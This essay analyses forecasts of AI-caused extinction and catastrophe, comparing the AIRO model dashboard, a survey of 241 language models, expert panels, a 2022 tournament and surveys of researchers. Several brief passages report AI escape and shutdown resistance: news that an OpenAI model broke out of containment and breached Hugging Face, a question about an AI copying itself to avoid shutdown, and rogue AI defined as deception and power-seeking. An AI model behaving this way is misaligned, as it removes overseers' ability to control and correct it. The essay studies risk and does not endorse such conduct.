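A forecast of extinction may depend heavily on this skill. If only a superintelligence could end humanity, then:

chance of extinction from AI = chance of superintelligence × chance of extinction if there is superintelligence

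Suppose, as an invented example, that a program gives a 34% chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 2.5% chance that it would then kill everyone by the end of that period. Multiplying the two gives 0.85%. The second number is a conditional forecast about something with no precedent, and any error in it changes the answer by the same factor. If the right figure were 10%, the answer would be 3.4%.

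Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for statements about causes. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue into the following year, so a crash could be more likely after a Democratic victory without the victory causing it. Similarly, extinction might be more likely in futures where governments pass emergency laws on AI, even if the laws reduce the danger, because the governments would have seen something alarming first.

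To test whether AI can tell these apart, the Institute's researchers are working with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. This shows the real effect of the change, but nobody yet knows whether skill at forecasting *Freeciv* carries over to the real world.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Alexander says that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, a proof produced with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A 5% forecast of an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

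In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025, which some readers had dismissed as industry hype, also underestimated progress.

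Forecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In the Institute's February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, the Institute announced that AI had probably matched the human score. Those dates already look late, though they could still turn out to be right because AI has yet to beat that score. In this survey, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, the opposite of the pattern Todd found.

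The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reviewed forecasts about threats to humanity that 169 people made in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed several-fold, and their records so far give little reason to prefer either group's estimate.

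Some older forecasts also held up well. In 2016, 352 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones, such as writing high-school essays. Alexander judged in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that their answers were about right overall.

Alexander reports in the later essay that some experts deny that AI progress poses any special problem for forecasters. There is a reasonable case for that view. If forecasters correctly give each of 20 unrelated events a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen, and people will remember it. The misses on AI are also related. If a single advance in training improves models at everything, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science will all be too slow, and a dozen misses may be little more evidence of a problem than one would be.

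The case for the 0.85% estimate is weaker if forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year, since bad luck alone would sometimes have made them expect too much. A list of famous misses can't show whether they have, because its compiler may leave out dull forecasts that were right. But Todd's comparison covered whole groups of forecasters and found that most expected slower progress than occurred. It seems more likely than not that a forecaster trained on ordinary questions will underestimate how far AI will have advanced by 2036.

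The same forecaster won't necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction by as much. In the invented example, doubling the chance of superintelligence from 34% to 68% would double the chance of extinction, to 1.7%. Even if superintelligence were certain, the chance of extinction would rise only to 2.5%. Reaching Hubinger's 10% would also require a higher estimate of how likely a superintelligence is to kill everyone, and a wrong forecast about the Riemann hypothesis is hardly evidence about that.

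The two parts of the estimate may still be connected. Superintelligence would be more dangerous if it arrived sooner than expected, because researchers would have had less time to solve alignment and governments less time to act. But more capable AI might also speed up work on alignment and on defences against attack. How someone weighs these effects depends on whether they think safety research needs decades or that AI can do most of it.

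### The limits of scoring rare events

A long record on ordinary questions would be more reassuring if it tested very small probabilities well. Suppose four forecasters give an event chances of 0.1%, 0.85%, 2% and 10%. The table shows the Brier score each would get, and how often 30 independent questions of the same kind would all resolve as no if that forecaster were right:

| Forecast | Score if the event doesn't happen | Score if it happens | Chance of no events in 30 questions |
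|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 97% |
| 0.85% | 0.00007 | 0.983 | 77% |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.960 | 55% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.810 | 4% |

If humanity survives, the lowest forecast will therefore score best, whether or not there was any reason for it.

Thirty comparable questions would be much more informative. If none of the events happened, a true rate of 10% would look doubtful, because it would produce that result only 4% of the time. But the same result would barely help distinguish 0.85% from 2% or 0.1%.

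No such set of questions exists for extinction. Testing forecasts over thirty separate decades would take three hundred years, and the danger would change as the technology did. Thirty forecasts about the same decade wouldn't be independent, since they would all concern the same world and the same AI systems.

Developers could have AI forecasters practise on rare events that people would survive. If the forecasters gave each event a 0.85% chance, about 350 questions would have to resolve without any of the events happening before the usual statistical test rejected that figure as too high. Metaculus scored only 297 questions of all kinds in its spring tournament.

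Errors in very small probabilities barely affect the Brier score, as the example of Bridgewater's correction showed, but Metaculus's logarithmic rule is stricter. If an event happened, a forecaster who had given it 0.85% would score about 247 points below one who had given it 10%. If it didn't happen, the lower forecast would score about 10 points better. The logarithmic rule discourages careless forecasts near zero, but forecasters receive the penalty only when a rare event happens.

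Good calibration on other questions may not carry over to forecasts of human extinction. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Researchers could discover that bias because they had outcomes to check, which they don't have for human extinction.

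Difficulties like these trouble some of the people who worry most about AI. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) discusses an essay from two years earlier, which argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Cotra strongly disagrees with its authors about the danger, but was more sympathetic to their argument than most people with similar fears. Cotra explains that scientists deliberately accept fewer kinds of evidence than a person may use in private, so that people who start from different beliefs can agree on the results.

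## Other automated forecasts of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also uses AI models to forecast catastrophes. On 11 September 2026, three days after Coxon resigned, it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. AIRO is the closest available comparison for the 0.85% estimate, and the Institute has named the models and defined the events they forecast. But AIRO's main questions are about catastrophe rather than extinction, so comparing its forecasts with the 0.85% estimate takes some arithmetic.

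### How AIRO works

The Institute uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale, with no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. All four came from two companies, both of which Coxon had worked for, so a "family" is evidently a product line rather than a company.

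The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs once a week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and key sources. The forecast deadlines range from six months away to 2100.

Besides catastrophes, the models forecast disempowerment and the harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. An incident can reach a given level of severity through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which treats one death as equivalent to $2.2 million in damage. A cyberattack could therefore reach this level without killing anyone.

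The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four models' forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. One extreme forecast can't move the median far, and weighting the models equally avoids having to decide which to trust most about an event that has never happened. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%, with a median of 6%. These figures imply an arithmetic mean of about 5.25% and a geometric mean of the odds equivalent to about 4.5%. The choice of averaging method matters much less here than it did for the five invented runs, because the highest forecast is only five times the lowest.

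The median can still jump when a new model enters the top four. Suppose the middle two models both gave 6%. If a newcomer that gave 1.5% displaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would drop to 3.75% even though the danger had not changed. Comparing the dashboard's figures from week to week therefore requires checking which models are in it.

### The launch forecasts

The models made the launch forecasts on 10 September. The last column of the table, calculated from the AI figures, gives the average yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe since the previous deadline, assuming none had happened by that deadline.

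| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Average yearly chance from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

The yearly chance rises almost thirtyfold and then halves. The rise suggests that the models rate today's AI as posing little danger and the AI that may follow it as posing much more. The fall after 2050 could occur even if the models don't predict that AI will become safer, because a forecaster who doesn't know whether advanced AI is dangerous should worry less with each decade that people live alongside it unharmed.

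AI accounts for about a quarter of the total risk over the next 12 months and about 70% of it by 2050. These shares are approximate because the Institute takes a separate median for each question.

A catastrophe counts as AI-caused only if AI is its "proximate cause", or most direct cause. A nuclear war between countries that feared each other's AI would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether a virus would qualify if a small group designed it with AI's help.

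The models' forecast of 6% for 2050 is three times the 2% that experts gave when the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, as its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes.

### If AI improves faster than expected

AIRO also tests how much the risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model first forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming the score turns out higher or lower than its median forecast.

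In September, the models' median forecast of the top score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model also gave a higher score with a 25% chance of being exceeded. Conditional on that higher score, their forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Multiplying the headline figure of 0.47% by that factor gives about 0.67%.

The factor of 1.42 is large for a surprise that would become visible within six months. It also gives some idea of how much the habit of underestimating AI progress might lower a forecast. If AI forecasters share that habit, their own conditional forecasts imply that 0.47% is somewhat too low. But the correction would be a fraction of a percentage point, far too small to reach Hubinger's 10%.

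AI forecasters have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so the 1.42 may be less reliable than the 0.47%. The 1.42 also doesn't measure what would happen if a company deliberately sped up or slowed down, because a conditional forecast isn't a claim about causes. The Institute's white paper covers deliberate choices separately and gives preliminary forecasts for several policy scenarios.

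### Comparing AIRO with 0.85%

AIRO has a forecast for the end of 2030 and one for the end of 2050, but the ten-year estimate runs to about September 2036. To fill the gap, suppose the yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe, h, stays constant from 2031 to 2050. The chance of getting through to the end of 2030 without one is 99.53%, and to the end of 2050 it is 94%, so:

0.9953 × (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.94

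This gives h = 0.285% a year. September 2036 comes about 5.7 years after the end of 2030:

chance by September 2036 = 1 − 0.9953 × (1 − 0.00285)^5.7 ≈ 2.1%

If the 0.85% refers to strict extinction and both forecasts are right, about two in five of these catastrophes (0.85 ÷ 2.1) would kill everyone by 2036.

That share depends heavily on when the danger comes. The table keeps AIRO's forecasts for 2030 and 2050 and changes only what happens between them:

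| Danger between 2031 and 2050 | Catastrophe by September 2036 | Share ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0.14% to 0.43% a year | 1.5% | 57% |
| Stays level | 2.1% | 41% |
| Half of it comes before September 2036 | 3.2% | 26% |

The steady rise best fits the pattern of AIRO's earlier forecasts. The third row would suit someone who expects superintelligence in the early 2030s and thinks its first few years will be the most dangerous.

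The calculation also assumes that every extinction scenario included in the 0.85% would count as a catastrophe in AIRO. That assumption fails if The Independent's system included indirect causes, such as a nuclear war provoked by AI, or if its definition of "end humanity" included disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. If the 0.85% was really a forecast of catastrophe, the calculated share of catastrophes ending in extinction would be meaningless. The two forecasts would then differ on the risk of catastrophe, with AIRO's about two and a half times as high.

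A two-in-five ratio of extinction to catastrophe is more pessimistic than the human forecasts described earlier, in which extinction was a quarter or a fifth as likely as catastrophe. Applying those human ratios to AIRO's 2.1% gives a 0.4% to 0.5% chance of extinction, so the September estimate is up to twice as high. That is fairly close agreement for an event like this one, and FutureSearch and Preseen differed by about as much over the treaty.

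The agreement is weaker for the individual models. If each model's forecast risk is spread over time in the same way as the ensemble's, GPT-6 Astra's 7.5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 implies a 2.6% chance by September 2036. A third of those catastrophes would have to end in extinction to match the 0.85% estimate. On the same assumption, Claude Opus 5's 1.5% implies only 0.5%, which is incompatible with a 0.85% chance of extinction because extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe.

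### One question put to 241 models

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which appeared in November, gives a much higher automated estimate. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely advances in AI are to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and serious disempowerment. The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model answered without web search, five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The 3,330 requests cost about $35 in total.

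The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers who had answered the same question disagreed far more, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The 10% is twelve times the September estimate, but Kauk's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment. The missing deadline alone could explain most of the gap. If all the risk comes by 2100 and is spread over time in the same way as in AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe, about a sixth of it falls before September 2036, which reduces the 10% to about 1.7%. Some of that 1.7% would be disempowerment without extinction, so the two estimates may not be far apart. This conversion would not apply to a forecaster who expects superintelligence within a few years, because they would put much more of the risk before 2036.

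Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) to 13.2% at $16. Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older models but weren't higher on average.

Extra reasoning hardly changed a model's best estimate but widened its 90% confidence range, mostly by raising the upper end. That upper end was 2.7 percentage points higher at maximum reasoning than at a medium setting. A single best estimate such as 0.85% therefore leaves out the part of a model's answer that depends most on how long it reasons.

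Single answers were also fairly noisy. Nearly half of the variation among them came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting, and the rest came from differences between models and settings. A p(doom) taken from one chatbot reply therefore reflects a good deal of chance. Averaging five runs removed most of this noise.

### Changing the question

Kauk used one English wording, so the study can't show how much the 10% figure depends on it. The models' answers about causes give some reason to think that wording matters. Kauk had each model choose the most likely main cause of the disaster from four options, listed in random order. The models chose "rogue AI", meaning that people lose control of AI systems, in 88% of answers. They chose competitive pressure to deploy unsafe AI in 10%, failures within organisations in about 1%, and malicious use by people in almost none.

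Two months earlier, Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to rank the ways AI could cause human extinction. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, all four chatbots ranked human misuse of AI, for instance to make biological weapons, as a more pressing threat than AI attacking people.

The two results don't directly contradict each other. A threat can be more pressing without being the most likely to kill everyone, and Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely disaster. Business Insider's chatbots were rejecting something like the robots of the *Terminator* films, whereas Kauk's definition of rogue AI covered deception, power-seeking and flawed objectives. Kauk's question also included permanent disempowerment, which a rogue AI could cause more easily than a terrorist could.

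Even so, someone who read only one of these results would get the wrong idea of the main danger in AI models' forecasts. A probability could shift in the same way if the question's wording suggested bioterrorism rather than superintelligence. This would be easy to check by asking the same system the September question in ten different wordings.

### How far to trust the models

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its case for AIRO mainly on the models' record. Models have become better at forecasting as their other abilities have improved, and in July one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Institute says only that there is "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasts may now be the best available. Models can also answer hundreds of questions about different deadlines and levels of harm without getting tired, and update their forecasts every week. The Institute still presents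 AIRO as a supplement to human forecasts rather than a replacement.

That record comes mostly from questions that resolved within months, so it is a weak basis for trusting forecasts about 2050. AIRO's 12-month forecast is no easier to check, because an event with a 0.01% chance of happening each year would take about 10,000 years to occur on average.

Choosing the most capable models may also make some forecasts worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then abruptly change course, as epidemics do. The models had to forecast a whole range of possible values rather than answer yes or no, and the more capable ones did worse. This pattern appeared in simulated epidemics, which the study paired with a control series that grew in a straight line, and in real data on COVID-19, measles, house prices and hyperinflation.

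The usual way of scoring forecasts can hide this failure. A test that scores only predictions of whether a number will pass some ordinary threshold doesn't measure how badly a model has judged the extreme values above it. When Merrill and colleagues included the extremes in the score, the relationship between capability and accuracy reversed for the same forecasts. They recommend scoring the size of errors as well as yes-or-no answers.

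AI progress may well belong to this class of problem, since it could accelerate and then either stall or lead to something new. If so, AIRO's rule of taking the highest-scoring models would favor models with this weakness. Doing well on yes-or-no questions is therefore poor evidence of good judgment about extremes such as human extinction, though this doesn't show that AIRO's forecasts are too low.

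Agreement between the models may also be less impressive than it looks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes the case for using language models instead of expert panels to estimate risks. Models train on academic literature, threat reports and technical documents, so they may have absorbed enough to give useful probabilities, especially when they receive the same evidence as a human panel. They can also explain their reasoning, so people can inspect and challenge it.

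But the same training gives models many of the same mistakes. A human panel is useful partly because its members have read different things and done different jobs. Kauk warns that the 241 answers are not independent judgments and probably echo training data, including published surveys of experts. The explanations in 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. The training data may also have included the survey question and people's answers to it. Developers' choices about how a model should behave can also shape its answers about AI risk. Only two developers made the models in AIRO's launch ensemble, so one such choice could affect half of its forecasts.

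A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n equally accurate forecasters make errors with a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones), their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

equivalent number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, AIRO's four models would be equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters, and Kauk's 241 to about 2. Adding a thousand more would not raise the total above 2. The narrow spread of Kauk's answers is therefore weak evidence of how close 10% is to the truth.

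Web searches by AIRO's models can reduce this problem if they find evidence that was not in the training data, but can make it worse if every model finds the same few surveys. If The Independent's system ran after 11 September, one of its 108 searches could have found AIRO's forecasts, in which case the rough agreement between the two would not confirm either.

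## Panels of experts and superforecasters

The human forecasts that these models may be repeating come from a few panels and surveys. The most recent to ask about catastrophe is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debate about AI rarely produces precise forecasts that could turn out wrong. LEAP collects such forecasts every month from 339 experts, including people in industry and academia, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public.

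The panel's ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Panel members also answered assuming that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow or rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

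| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied chance by September 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 2.2% |

The first three columns of figures are the median expert's answers. The last column fills the gap in the same way as for AIRO, by assuming that the yearly chance of catastrophe, h, stays constant from 2031 to 2050. For the first row:

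0.997 × (1 − h)²⁰ = 0.98, so h ≈ 0.086% a year

chance by September 2036 = 1 − 0.997 × (1 − 0.00086)^5.7 ≈ 0.79%

The September estimate of 0.85% is slightly higher than the experts' figure for catastrophe, although extinction is a much narrower event. If extinction is a quarter or a fifth as likely as catastrophe, the experts' answers imply a 0.16% to 0.2% chance of extinction, and the system's estimate is four or five times as high. But if "end humanity" meant a catastrophe in the system's estimate, the two figures are almost the same.

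The result also depends on how the risk is spread over time. If half of the experts' risk for 2031 to 2050 fell before September 2036, the chance of a catastrophe by then would be 1.15%. About three quarters of those catastrophes would still have to kill everyone for the chance of extinction to reach 0.85%.

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so the rapid scenario arguably deserves more weight than the panel gave it. Applying the same ratios to that scenario gives a 0.4% to 0.5% chance of extinction, still below the system's estimate. The Institute describes the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios as roughly fivefold, which fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

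In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws.

The experts also gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the Forecasting Research Institute reported when it launched AIRO. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Those who attributed more to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. So part of their disagreement with the others is about what counts as a disaster caused by AI, rather than how dangerous the century will be.

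### Harms small enough to check

Respondents to the ninth survey also estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters evidently think AI could do serious harm, even though they have been far less worried than experts about extinction.

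Experts and superforecasters both thought that, if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The causes they mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

Forecasts like these can resolve while people are still alive to learn from them. Harford sees the same advantage in AIRO's questions about smaller losses, whose answers might help us judge the larger risks. How much they help would depend on the event. If a faulty AI update shut down payment systems and cost $100 billion, it would support the people who had expected serious accidents, but it would be little evidence about whether a superintelligence would try to kill everyone or be able to.

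### The 2022 tournament

The Institute had asked an earlier panel about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The panel included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on different threats. They first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in teams and revised them over the later stages. The Institute rewarded accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

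The usual rewards for accuracy don't work for forecasts about 2100 or about extinction. The tournament instead used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. If participants expect each other to think hard and answer honestly, their best guess at the others' answers should be close to their own best estimate of the truth. However, someone with an unusual but correct insight scores badly unless others share it.

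The earlier comparison between catastrophe and extinction came from this tournament. AI experts gave catastrophe a 12% chance by 2100 and extinction a 3% chance. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the superforecasters' unrounded figures as 2.1% and 0.38%. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the median estimate was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts in all fields.

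The forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 come to about 0.05% per decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for AI experts if the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years, so the 0.85% estimate is higher than both. The superforecasters expected hardly any of the risk to come soon, and gave extinction from AI by 2030 a one-in-a-million chance.

Participants last changed these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the Institute asked superforecasters to assume that AI would reach roughly human-level ability, or transform the economy, by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%. That was only a third of the AI experts' estimate without that assumption, so the superforecasters' expectation of slower AI progress explains only part of the gap between the groups.

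The LEAP experts' 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is less than half the 12% from the tournament, even though four years of faster progress than most people predicted would be expected to raise the estimate. The most likely reason is that the two panels consist of different people, which seems to matter more than the years between them. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Those experts may have thought about the danger more than most, or their worry may have drawn them to the movement in the first place.

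The estimates also varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%. Some of the extreme answers reflected little thought. Some participants later complained that people in their teams had put in little effort, and said that a few had given an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

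The Institute also looked at the fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers. The superforecasters in this group gave extinction from AI a median chance of only 0.088%, and the experts in it also gave much lower estimates than other experts. People who are good at this kind of prediction tend to be more accurate on short-term questions, so there is some reason to take their lower figures seriously. But nobody knows whether they are also more accurate on questions about 2100.

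Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions doesn't settle the dispute either, because superforecasters and experts have done about equally well so far.

### Eight weeks of argument

Months of discussion in the tournament had left the two sides far apart, so in April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger and 11 worried about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community.

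For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. They forecast the probability of an "existential catastrophe" due to AI by 2100. The term covered extinction or a collapse with no recovery, such as a population that stays below a million for at least a million years, but not disempowerment alone.

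The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the disagreement. They also mostly agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%.

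The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen next. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. Sceptics also thought that killing every human would remain difficult, that AI systems would less often develop goals leading to extinction, and that society would respond better to the danger. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

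This difference in timing explains why the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were surprisingly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. Many sceptics also considered their own forecasts of existential catastrophe worryingly high. But the September question covers only the ten years to 2036, and anyone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 will put very little of the danger in that period.

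These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on new continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

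Readers of the report disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One pointed out that people who predict a break with all precedent have to rely on long arguments, because the historical record can't support their prediction. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable, and that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both points seem logically sound to me, but they don't settle how large the risk is.

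The two sides would also need different evidence to change their minds. The most informative questions for the worried group were about progress in alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. One of the best questions for both was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the Institute calculated that answering even a question this good would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people's views on AI risk depend partly on what their peers think.

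Some evidence of the sort the sceptics wanted may have arrived since. In July 2026, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentioned recent news that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That falls short of an AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, but it is a real event rather than a theoretical argument. The news came after LEAP's ninth survey closed, so the experts' 0.3% for 2030 doesn't reflect it.

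Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't resolve much, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. As with the five invented runs, the choice of average depends on why the forecasts differ.

### The Delphi study

A much larger panel gave much higher estimates, but for a much milder kind of disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

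The experts considered 24 risks, with each expert rating only those in their own area. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Assuming organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing harm at that level, and misalignment about 17%.

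Axios reported the first result as a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that "could kill millions". But a disaster could count as catastrophic in this study without killing anyone, if it cost enough money. Even a million deaths would be about one eight-hundredth of the number LEAP's definition requires.

The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile, even after allowing for their different definitions. LEAP's experts gave roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. That threshold should be easier to reach than the Delphi study's top level, at least for deaths, and the forecast covers every kind of AI accident or attack. Yet the Delphi experts gave higher figures for several individual risks, including 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for the centralisation of power.

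Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi study also counted harms without a price or a death toll, such as a global collapse of democracy. It also reported means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reported medians. Its experts may also have been unusually worried. Of the 826 invited people whose responses Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned about AI than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in.

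They also warn against combining the 24 figures to get the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the risks overlap and a single disaster could belong to several categories.

The study is more useful for comparing risks and for showing how much experts think precautions would help. When experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures, their estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and to 9% for misalignment. If experts forecasting extinction reason similarly, a forecast like 0.85% already includes a guess about how much governments and companies will do to reduce the danger.

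### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of the whole field reach many more people than panels do, but require much less work from each person. The best-known one, from 2023, received answers from 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its main question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

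Kauk later asked language models the same question. The researchers' 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.85% estimate, for the same reasons the models' 10% isn't.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers in the survey put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so the researchers known to hold this view make up about 5% to 7% of those invited. The rest of the field could be more worried or less.

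Some people declined to take the survey because they disliked the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading them. He argues that asking about extinction in this way inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics also declined, the survey overstates how worried the field is.

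At a public event at Harvard University on AI risk, the audience's median answer beforehand to a similar question was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, but self-selection may not account for all of the difference. The organisers also asked more than two years later, changed the wording slightly, and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

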